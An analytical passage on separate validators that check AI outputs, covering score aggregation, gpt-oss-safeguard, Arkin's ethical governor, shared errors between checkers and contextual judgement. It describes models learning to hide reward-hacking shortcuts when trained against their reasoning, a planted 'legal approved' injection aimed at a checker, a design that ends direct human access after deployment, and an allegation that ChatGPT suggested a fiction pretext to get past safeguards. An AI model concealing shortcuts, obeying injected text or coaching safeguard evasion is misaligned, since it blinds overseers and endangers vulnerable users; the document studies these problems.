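Averaging allows good scores on four values to offset a grave breach of the fifth. Adding modules makes this worse. With nine modules at 0.05 and privacy at 0.95, the equally weighted average is only 0.14, and Kurishita proposes many further modules for images, sound and symbolic reasoning. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop the letter in the five-module case, but it would also stop a letter that raised only slight concern in every module, with all five scoring it 0.23, because the average is the same.

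Taking the maximum avoids the problem, since one high score is enough to block an output, but it also causes more false alarms. If each of five modules wrongly reaches the threshold on 1% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, the validator will block 4.9% of harmless outputs. With ten modules, it will block 9.6%.

Another option is a veto, which lets any module block an output by itself. If every module has the same threshold, a veto blocks the same outputs as taking the maximum score. Its advantage is that the thresholds can differ. An operator might let the safety module block at 0.6 but the fairness module only at 0.9, if the fairness module often raised false alarms.

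Vetoes can also cause harm. A message might tell a paramedic about an unconscious patient's allergy. A privacy module that checked only for medical disclosures might give it 0.95, and a veto would then block a message that could save the patient's life. Averaging would let it through, but only because the other modules found nothing wrong, and they found nothing wrong with the letter about the neighbour's cancer either. Neither method can distinguish the two disclosures, because they differ in why the information is shared and with whom. The privacy module or the reasoning engine has to take that into account before the scores are combined. If neither does, a high score from one module could trigger a closer examination instead of an automatic block.

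Kurishita gives the weighted average only as an example, and allows for weights that change with context and for more complex formulas. The design leaves these for a group of AI agents to choose.

### Control after deployment

This group, the Federation of Ethical Agents, sets the weights and thresholds, oversees the validator's training and maintains the baseline. Kurishita divides the agents into roles, such as evaluation, auditing, security and research, and has them decide by vote. A simple majority is enough for minor matters. Most operational decisions need a larger majority, such as 66% or 75%, and major changes to the baseline need unanimity or close to it.

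People help write the first baseline and approve the system before launch. Someone then issues an irreversible DEPLOY command, which connects the live foundation model, gives the federation full control and ends direct human access to the model and the validator. From then on people have a "strategic" role, in which they review cases that the system escalates, audit its records and cast a weighted vote on major changes to the baseline. Kurishita justifies limiting people to this role by arguing that human review is too slow for continuous oversight, that people can be biased, and that access would let them tamper with the system.

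These are real concerns, but the restriction prevents an operator from quickly replacing a faulty check, which is one of the main benefits of checking at runtime. If the property company discovered that its validator was letting tenants' medical details through, it could not raise the weight of privacy itself and would have to persuade the agents to do so. Kurishita is also inconsistent about who prevails in a disagreement. The federation may override a human recommendation in exceptional circumstances if enough agents agree and record a justification, yet human reviewers have "the final say" on recommendations that the federation puts to them.

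### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI has put a simpler arrangement into production. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model in two sizes that anyone can download, run and modify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The content can be a user's message, a model's output or a whole conversation. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner.

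The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content to check in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and the formatted verdict in another, so the developer's software can act on the verdict while people inspect the reasoning. The developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. If two principles conflict, the model has to resolve the conflict in its reasoning, with whatever guidance the policy gives, because there are no value modules and no formula for combining scores.

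Operators can change the policy just by editing its text, whereas a trained classifier would need retraining. They can also adopt policies that others have written. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for the model (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning, rewarding the model when its labelling of content under a policy matched the judgement of human experts. Labelled examples still matter, but they teach the model to apply a policy, including policies it has not met before, whereas a classifier's examples fix the boundary for one policy. The experts' influence probably persists even when a developer supplies a new policy, because the model has learned to read vague wording as those experts would.

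By October 2025, OpenAI was using Safety Reasoner to evaluate the outputs of image generation and Sora 2, a video model, step by step and block unsafe ones as the system produced them. For biology and self-harm, it was the slower stage of a two-stage check like the one on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI launched a new model, it often started with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for checking, then adjusted the policies as it learned more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, far more than a keyword lookup would need.

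OpenAI suggests using the model alongside simpler checkers, not as a replacement for them. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a provider of open-source safety tools, suggests connecting the model to Osprey, ROOST's rules engine, so that rules handle clear cases, such as keyword matches, and call the model only for ambiguous ones, such as satire or coded language.

### A letter under a short policy

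The guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with around 10,000. The guide advises policy writers to avoid words such as "usually", state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and provide a way to send ambiguous cases to a person. The invented policy below, for the property company, is shorter than the guide advises but has the same four parts.

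| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide whether the letter breaks this policy. Return a verdict (violation, no violation or escalate), the rule, your confidence and a one-sentence reason. |
| Definition | A *lawful step* is one that the tenancy agreement or a court order allows. |
| Violation | L1: The letter threatens the tenant, openly or by implication, with anything other than a lawful step. |
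| No violation | L2: The letter states what the tenant owes and asks for payment. L3: It accurately describes a lawful step. |
| Priority | L1 prevails over L2 and L3. |
| Escalate | E1: The verdict depends on a fact that the material does not contain. |
| Examples | "Pay by Friday or we will change the locks": violation. "If you do not pay, we may apply to the court": no violation. |

Suppose the assistant drafts this message: "You owe two months' rent. If we do not hear from you by Friday, our contractor will visit to deal with your belongings." Neither a list of slurs nor the company's rule about eviction would stop it.

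A policy-reading model might first classify the letter's opening sentence as a statement of debt, which L2 allows. The second sentence is harder to judge because "deal with" could mean to remove, store or repair. The contractor will come only if the tenant stays silent, which makes the visit look like a penalty, and the letter cites no agreement or court order. L1 covers implied threats and overrides L2. The model could therefore return "violation", rule L1, medium confidence, and explain that the letter implies the company will take the tenant's belongings without legal authority. The company's software could then block the letter or ask the assistant for another draft.

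But if the tenant had emailed the week before to ask the company to remove a broken wardrobe, the same sentence might be a clumsy reply to her request. E1 would then arguably be the better verdict, but the model can't take the email into account unless someone supplies it. Two careful people could disagree about whether L1 or E1 applies.

The company could resolve this by adding a line to the policy, such as one saying that any mention of a tenant's belongings counts as a threat unless the conversation includes her request, and then immediately run the letter again. This resembles adding exceptions to a rule-based filter, and the list of amendments will never be complete either. Unlike a filter's rules, though, L1 can also apply to threats nobody has listed, such as a hint that the company might tell the tenant's employer about her debt.

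The verdict's "medium" confidence rating calls for some caution because, in the guide's format, the model writes the rating itself. The guide has no figures on how often verdicts marked "high" are correct, so the company would have to find out by comparing a sample of verdicts with its own staff's judgements.

### Scores and stated limits

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and the two gpt-oss models they are based on. The first test used OpenAI's own policies and labels. The others used a moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people sent to a chatbot.

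| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The percentages in the first column look low partly because the test is strict. Each model received several policies together, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. But an operator who checks every output against several policies needs all the verdicts to be right, and the best model achieved that only about half the time. The guide also reports that accuracy falls slightly with each policy a developer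 adds.

Training on policy labelling raised accuracy on the first test by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller. On the two published datasets the gains were only 2.5 to 4.2 points, possibly because the first test is closest to what OpenAI trained the models to do. Model size made little difference, and on ToxicChat the smaller model scored slightly higher.

These figures do not show that a policy-reading model outperforms a simpler checker, because all six models tested are language models that can reason. The tables include no keyword filter, rule-based filter or trained classifier. They also lack a comparison at a fixed false-positive rate, which F1 does not measure.

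OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. OpenAI also says that the model takes a lot of time and computation, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. It recommends the model mainly where harms are new or changing, where a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, where examples are scarce, or where a good explanation matters more than speed. The property company would fit, since it is unlikely to have thousands of labelled letters to tenants, but a large platform that has filtered the same kind of abuse for years probably would not.

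OpenAI did not directly reward or penalize the models' written reasoning during training, so a model could reach the right label through bad reasoning and still receive its reward. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content and can use language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. In the tenant's case, the model might cite a clause about belongings that the policy doesn't contain. Anyone relying on the explanation to defend the verdict would need to check it against the policy.

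A letter could also contain instructions aimed at the checker, such as a line saying that the legal department has approved it and the verdict must be "no violation". In a related OpenAI test, a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" although the system message forbade it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI does not know why the scores fell. It tested the models as chatbots, not classifiers, so an operator would have to repeat the test with instructions hidden in the content under review.

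## Why the validator is separate from the model it checks

The idea of a separate ethical checker is older than foundation models. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sat between the software that chose the robot's actions and the hardware that carried them out, and it could veto any use of lethal force. Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

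### How Arkin's ethical governor worked

The governor first turned the robot's data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compared these with prohibitions and obligations written in formal logic. The prohibitions came from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and the obligations came only from the rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation required an attack.

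If a proposed attack passed, the governor searched the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. A table set the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. If no combination met the limit, the governor suppressed the attack.

Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation. In one case, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Many people would dispute that decision, but they could trace it to the table entry that allowed it.

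The governor is a precedent for separating the checker from the system it checks, but not for the validator's ethical reasoning, because the governor was a rule-based filter. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He later told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care.

### The argument for separation

Kurishita's validator and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner are also separate from the models they check. The argument for this arrangement has three premises:

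1. Whatever led the model astray does not affect a separate checker.
2. The checker's errors differ from the model's, so it catches some of them.
3. People can test and update the checker without changing the model.

The premise about what leads a model astray is partly true. The assistant that writes to the tenant may have had a long conversation with a manager who wants the rent by Friday, and its developers trained it to be helpful. Neither affects a checker that sees only the letter. Arkin's governor was even more isolated. The robot's control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, but the governor received only logical statements, so nobody could persuade it to fire.

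A validator loses some of this insulation as it gains context, because reading the conversation to understand the letter also exposes it to the manager's excuses. The text under review can also influence any language model that judges it. Mistakes may also come from training. If the assistant is wrong about what landlords may legally do, a second copy of the same model will probably be wrong too, even if it hasn't seen the conversation.

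Arkin's governor could share the robot's mistakes in a different way, because it relied on the robot's sensors. If the robot mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor would have assessed the attack as one on a troop carrier. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that their design assumed accurate identification of targets, and they planned to add information from outside the robot.

### How often two checkers make the same mistake

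Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and the operator blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same outputs, both miss 10% and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

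shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both checkers miss | Out of 1,000 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 100 |

The two middle values come from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, in which 15 open models judged whether statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' activations with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama, and 0.26 for two from different families. Even at 0.26, the second checker in the example would miss a third of the harmful outputs that the first missed.

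Choosing a checker from another model family made little difference to shared errors in these experiments. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest was the overlap that two inaccurate models would have by chance, so a checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence. For example, suppose the first checker misses 10% of harmful outputs and the second is a keyword filter that misses 60%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. Replacing the filter with a language model that misses 10% would reduce that to 4.2%, even if its errors had a correlation of 0.36 with the first checker's.

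Two earlier studies suggest that errors become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models in general. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

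These percentages can't go into the formula as values of ρ. They show how often two wrong answers match, and if the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", two wrong verdicts on the same output always match. But they suggest that models often go wrong for similar reasons, which is a problem when one model judges another. In the same study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

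Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Only agreement above that level suggests a shared cause. The basic measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

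so observed agreement of 91% would give a similarity of 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also takes account of how much probability each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

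Adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

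Overlap does have one advantage. If two checkers wrongly flag the same harmless output, they obstruct one output instead of two. Goel and colleagues similarly say that combined safety measures would ideally have independent benefits but overlapping side effects.

All of these experiments used questions with accepted answers, so they don't show how much a model and its validator share ethical blind spots. The overlap could be greater on ethical questions, since developers may train their models on similar human judgements of what is harmful.

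### Testing and updating the checker alone

The third premise largely holds for updates. Arkin's team stored the laws of war separately from each mission's rules, so an operator could change the mission's rules without altering the laws. Changing the laws required two-key authorisation. The property company could likewise edit its letter policy without modifying the assistant.

Testing a validator alone is less informative than testing it with the model it checks, because the validator matters most on the outputs that the model got wrong. Similarly, if separate tests show that two checkers each miss 10% of bad outputs, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and the operator has to run both on the same outputs to find out. Results can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model, since the new one may make mistakes that the old test set doesn't contain.

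Labelling outputs for these tests takes time, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. The tester gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test finds those six errors but misses the other four, because a model that consistently gives the wrong answer doesn't contradict itself. It would also miss the error of a validator that consistently treated threats as polite reminders.

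### When verdicts feed back into training

Developers can also use a validator's verdicts to train the model, which weakens the separation between them. Suppose the model produces 100 harmful letters and the validator catches 90. If training eliminates those 90 and changes nothing else, the validator misses all ten that remain. The model now produces 90% fewer harmful letters, but the validator's recall on them is zero, even though it would still score 90% on the old test set. In practice, the model might also learn to write new kinds of harmful letters that the validator passes.

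The risk is greater if the checker reads the model's written reasoning, as Kurishita's validator might. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to this reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

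The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change.

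Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* similarly recommends training on the final output and never on the evidence used to detect misbehaviour. The essay discusses OpenAI experiments in which models under strong training pressure learned to hide their intentions, but the same method under light pressure produced more capable and better-aligned agents. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

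*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that later models could partly inherit the concealment if developers start training them on the affected models' reasoning. A developer could use one validator in training and keep a second out of training, but the second would help only where it catches errors that the first misses.

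### Ethical judgement inside the model

The opposing view is that ethical judgement belongs in the model itself. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

A model with good judgement can write a considerate letter from the start and suggest a payment plan, whereas a validator can mostly only block a bad draft or send it back. The model's judgement can also guide steps that no checker examines, such as choosing which of the tenant's records to open. A validator may also be too weak to understand a much more capable model's work, although OpenAI found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model when it could read that model's reasoning.

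A model with bad judgement will use the same judgement to assess its own work. If training has taught it that frightening tenants is acceptable, asking it to think longer may only produce a better justification for doing it. A company that buys access to the model usually can't retrain it, but can add a separate validator.

Arkin planned to use both approaches. In the abstract of his earlier report, reproduced on the page *robot ethics*, he recommends suppressing unethical behaviour after the fact and building ethical constraints into behaviour from the start. His team made the simulated drone try to attack every enemy only to demonstrate the governor. Google likewise combines training with safeguards at runtime and monitoring after launch.

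A less obvious drawback of combining them is that better training can make a larger share of the checker's flags false alarms. The checker in the earlier example raised about 11 false alarms for every correct flag. If better training reduced the harmful outputs from 1,000 in a million to 100 and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 90 and raise 9,999 false alarms, about 111 for every correct flag. The checker would still reduce the harmful outputs that get through from 100 to ten. Whether that is worth nearly 10,000 interruptions depends on how much harm the 90 it caught would have done, and the answer may well differ between rude letters and evictions.

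## What context a validator needs

How often a validator is wrong also depends on the context it receives. Four kinds can change a verdict. The surrounding words may negate a phrase, quote it or make it ironic. The earlier conversation may show what a sentence refers to. The situation includes who is asking, who will read the answer and what service they are using. Local norms are the laws and customs of the place where the output will take effect.

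### One phrase in different contexts

Suppose the assistant drafts a letter to a tenant that says "we will change the locks on Friday". If the validator has only the information that she owes rent, it should probably block the letter, because it reads as a threat to lock her out of her home. Each row below adds a different fact to the validator's information.

| Kind of context | What the validator learns | Reasonable verdict |
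|---|---|---|
| Surrounding words | The letter says: "Your last landlord wrote 'we will change the locks on Friday'. We will never do that." | Pass |
| Earlier conversation | The tenant's keys went missing on Monday and she asked for new locks. | Pass |
| Situation | A housing charity is using the assistant to write sample letters, so that its advisers learn to recognise unlawful threats. | Pass |
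| Local norms | The flat is in California, which forbids landlords to lock out tenants over unpaid rent. | Block |
| Local norms | The flat is in Texas, which allows it under strict conditions, including notice and a new key for the tenant. | Escalate, to check the conditions |

A filter that matches "change the locks" would return the same verdict in every row. Context can also make innocent words harmful. "See you on Friday" is a threat if the previous letter said the recipient would be hurt that day.

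The output includes the words around a phrase, but the validator has to be given any other context. The system's logs usually hold the conversation. The operator has to describe the service and its location, since a property manager who asks for a letter is unlikely to mention which state's housing law applies.

### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Judging the letter that quotes the previous landlord depends on a distinction from the philosophy of language between *using* a claim and *mentioning* it. Someone who writes that a vaccine is dangerous uses the claim, while someone who criticises a neighbour for calling it dangerous only mentions the claim, even though the two texts can share most of their words.

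In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether checkers can distinguish hateful or false statements from counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge them. They paired each statement with a reply. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.4 words. They then asked several checkers whether each text was hateful.

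| Checker | Hateful statements caught | Counterspeech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 73.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 8.9% |

The ToxiGen classifier flagged the replies slightly more often than the hate speech. GPT-4 beat all three trained classifiers on both measures, so its higher recall did not come from a stricter setting. It did this without any written reasoning, because it had to answer with a single letter. The margins of error are wide, at 5 to 10 points for the false flags, and the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

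Like a keyword filter, GPT-4 still mistook mentions of hateful language for use. When Gligorić and colleagues asked it whether each text used or mentioned the language, it classified 20% of the counterspeech as use. Across hate and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread this way and 4.5% of the others. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, even though quotation marks ought to signal a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that people quote word for word when the language is more severe. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people but only 1% of those that defended women.

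Most of these errors disappeared when the prompt defined the distinction, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to think step by step. False flags on counterspeech against hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while recall fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The examples alone reduced false flags to 5.0%, and the definition alone reduced them to 5.4%. Gligorić and colleagues did not test step-by-step thinking by itself, so their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other two.

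GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors probably misread quotations less often. The property company could still easily add a line to its letter policy about quoted threats. Tests of newer models have focused on context outside the text, where the models are often still too cautious.

### The person and the setting

A fasting plan may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with diabetes. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harms of health and financial advice depend on context in this way, while safety tests tend to focus on dangers that are the same for everyone.

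*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the setting matters when judging requests that look harmful. Its contexts are based on contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by its setting's norms about who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark has 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the majority verdict became the label.

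Context changed people's judgements (p < 0.0001), though the p-value does not show how large the effect was. Seven models then judged the same items, and the lab reports how often each agreed with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often (89.5%), followed by Llama 3 70B (86.1%). GPT-4o agreed least often (77.8%), below the smaller GPT-4o mini (81.0%). If people had always accepted the safe version of a request and rejected the unsafe one, a checker that ignored context would have agreed with them exactly half the time. The models therefore seem to have used context, though even the best one disagreed with the human majority on about one verdict in ten. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models, and users would see these as needless refusals.

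The setting also determines what words mean. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to obscure high haircuts is a request for help with misleading investors. A checker without this definition has no basis for flagging the request. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for such cases in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Other models wrote the answers. Three more models labelled the prompts and answers, and the team kept an item only if at least two chose the same category of harm or agreed that there was none.

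The test set has 2,275 items. These are the F1 scores of some of the checkers that Choi and colleagues compared:

| Checker | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (strict version) | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

ExpGuard scored 15.3 points higher than WildGuard on responses, a lead Choi and colleagues emphasise, but only 5.5 points higher than Aegis-Guard. When they retrained ExpGuard without the specialist material, its score on prompts fell by 8.0 points, which is most of its lead over WildGuard. On responses, the part that matters for an output check, it fell by only 0.7 points. An answer that explains how to hide losses may be recognisable as harmful from its ordinary language even if the question isn't.

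The labels deserve some caution too. Team members who had worked in banking checked the finance items and agreed closely with the models, but no doctor or lawyer checked the rest. One finance question, about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result), is labelled harmful. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, but many platforms forbid it. The right verdict therefore depends on local norms that the question doesn't mention.

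ExpGuard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", which shows that specialist knowledge can come from training examples as well as from reasoning. But ExpGuard's training and test items came from the same process, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on real conversations.

### Harm across several turns

Some harm appears only across several outputs. If the manager has the assistant send the tenant a courteous reminder every two hours for a week, each letter complies with the company's policy because it only states what she owes and asks for payment, but together the 84 letters are harassment. A validator could detect this only if it had a record of what the assistant had already sent.

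Conversations can also drift. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user with an innocent purpose makes a request that sounds harmful and then explains it. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, and later says that it is for a marketing course. They took 398 such requests, with purposes adapted from CASE-Bench, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. One model judged how fully each conversation gave the user the information they legitimately needed. Another scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, and each conversation received the score of its most harmful answer.

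The table gives the share of useful information supplied, with the average harm score in brackets.

| Model | Request alone | Purpose stated at once | Several turns, purpose explained | Several turns, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% (1.4) | 63.2% (1.6) | 65.4% (2.7) | 42.8% (2.1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% (1.5) | 45.9% (1.5) | 49.9% (2.1) | 28.5% (1.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% (2.0) | 52.1% (2.4) | 57.4% (3.6) | 31.4% (2.8) |
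| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% (1.5) | 70.7% (2.3) | 75.2% (3.9) | 49.6% (3.3) |

Stating the purpose at once roughly doubled the useful information and barely raised the harm score for GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Explaining it over several turns produced slightly more information but noticeably more harm. Part of the increase in harm comes from the scoring, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad answer. The last column adjusts for this. Qwen's harm score rose by 2.4 points in conversations with an explanation and by 1.8 in those without, so the explanation caused only a small part of the rise.

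These tests covered models that answer users, not validators, but they show that a validator would have to check later turns as well as the first. Conversations in which the model refused outright on the first turn ended up about as harmful as the rest, so an operator that tested its system only on opening requests would miss the problem.

### What the Raine complaint alleges

The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a much graver failure and illustrates the difference between flagging individual messages and understanding a conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. His parents also allege that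 Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, later filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

If these figures are right, detection worked fairly well, but each flag applied to only one message. A system that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of the 377 flagged messages.

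Adding up the flags would help only to a point, because errors on one person's messages are correlated. A novelist writing a book about suicide could set off the same false alarm every day for months. To tell the novelist from a teenager in danger, a checker has to consider the messages together. The amended complaint alleges that Adam uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and that when he spoke of leaving a sign for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to. Together, these exchanges indicate an emergency far more clearly than a score for any single message could.

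A validator also needs to see how a person's use changes over time. The amended complaint alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The share of his messages containing such language may therefore have changed little, and a monitor that tracked only the share could have missed the deterioration.

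Even a validator that understood the conversation would have had no effect unless a person or the system acted on its verdict. The amended complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Both sides thus appeal to the whole conversation. A checker that scored each reply separately would presumably have approved every referral, and could not have detected that the referrals weren't working.

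There has been no verdict on these allegations. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four more private suits, filed in October, that the advocacy group behind them expects to join the same proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* treats OpenAI's liability as unresolved.

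### False, costly and misleading context

A validator usually cannot check what users say about themselves. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* describes the complaint in the Raine case, which alleges that Adam got past safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested this.

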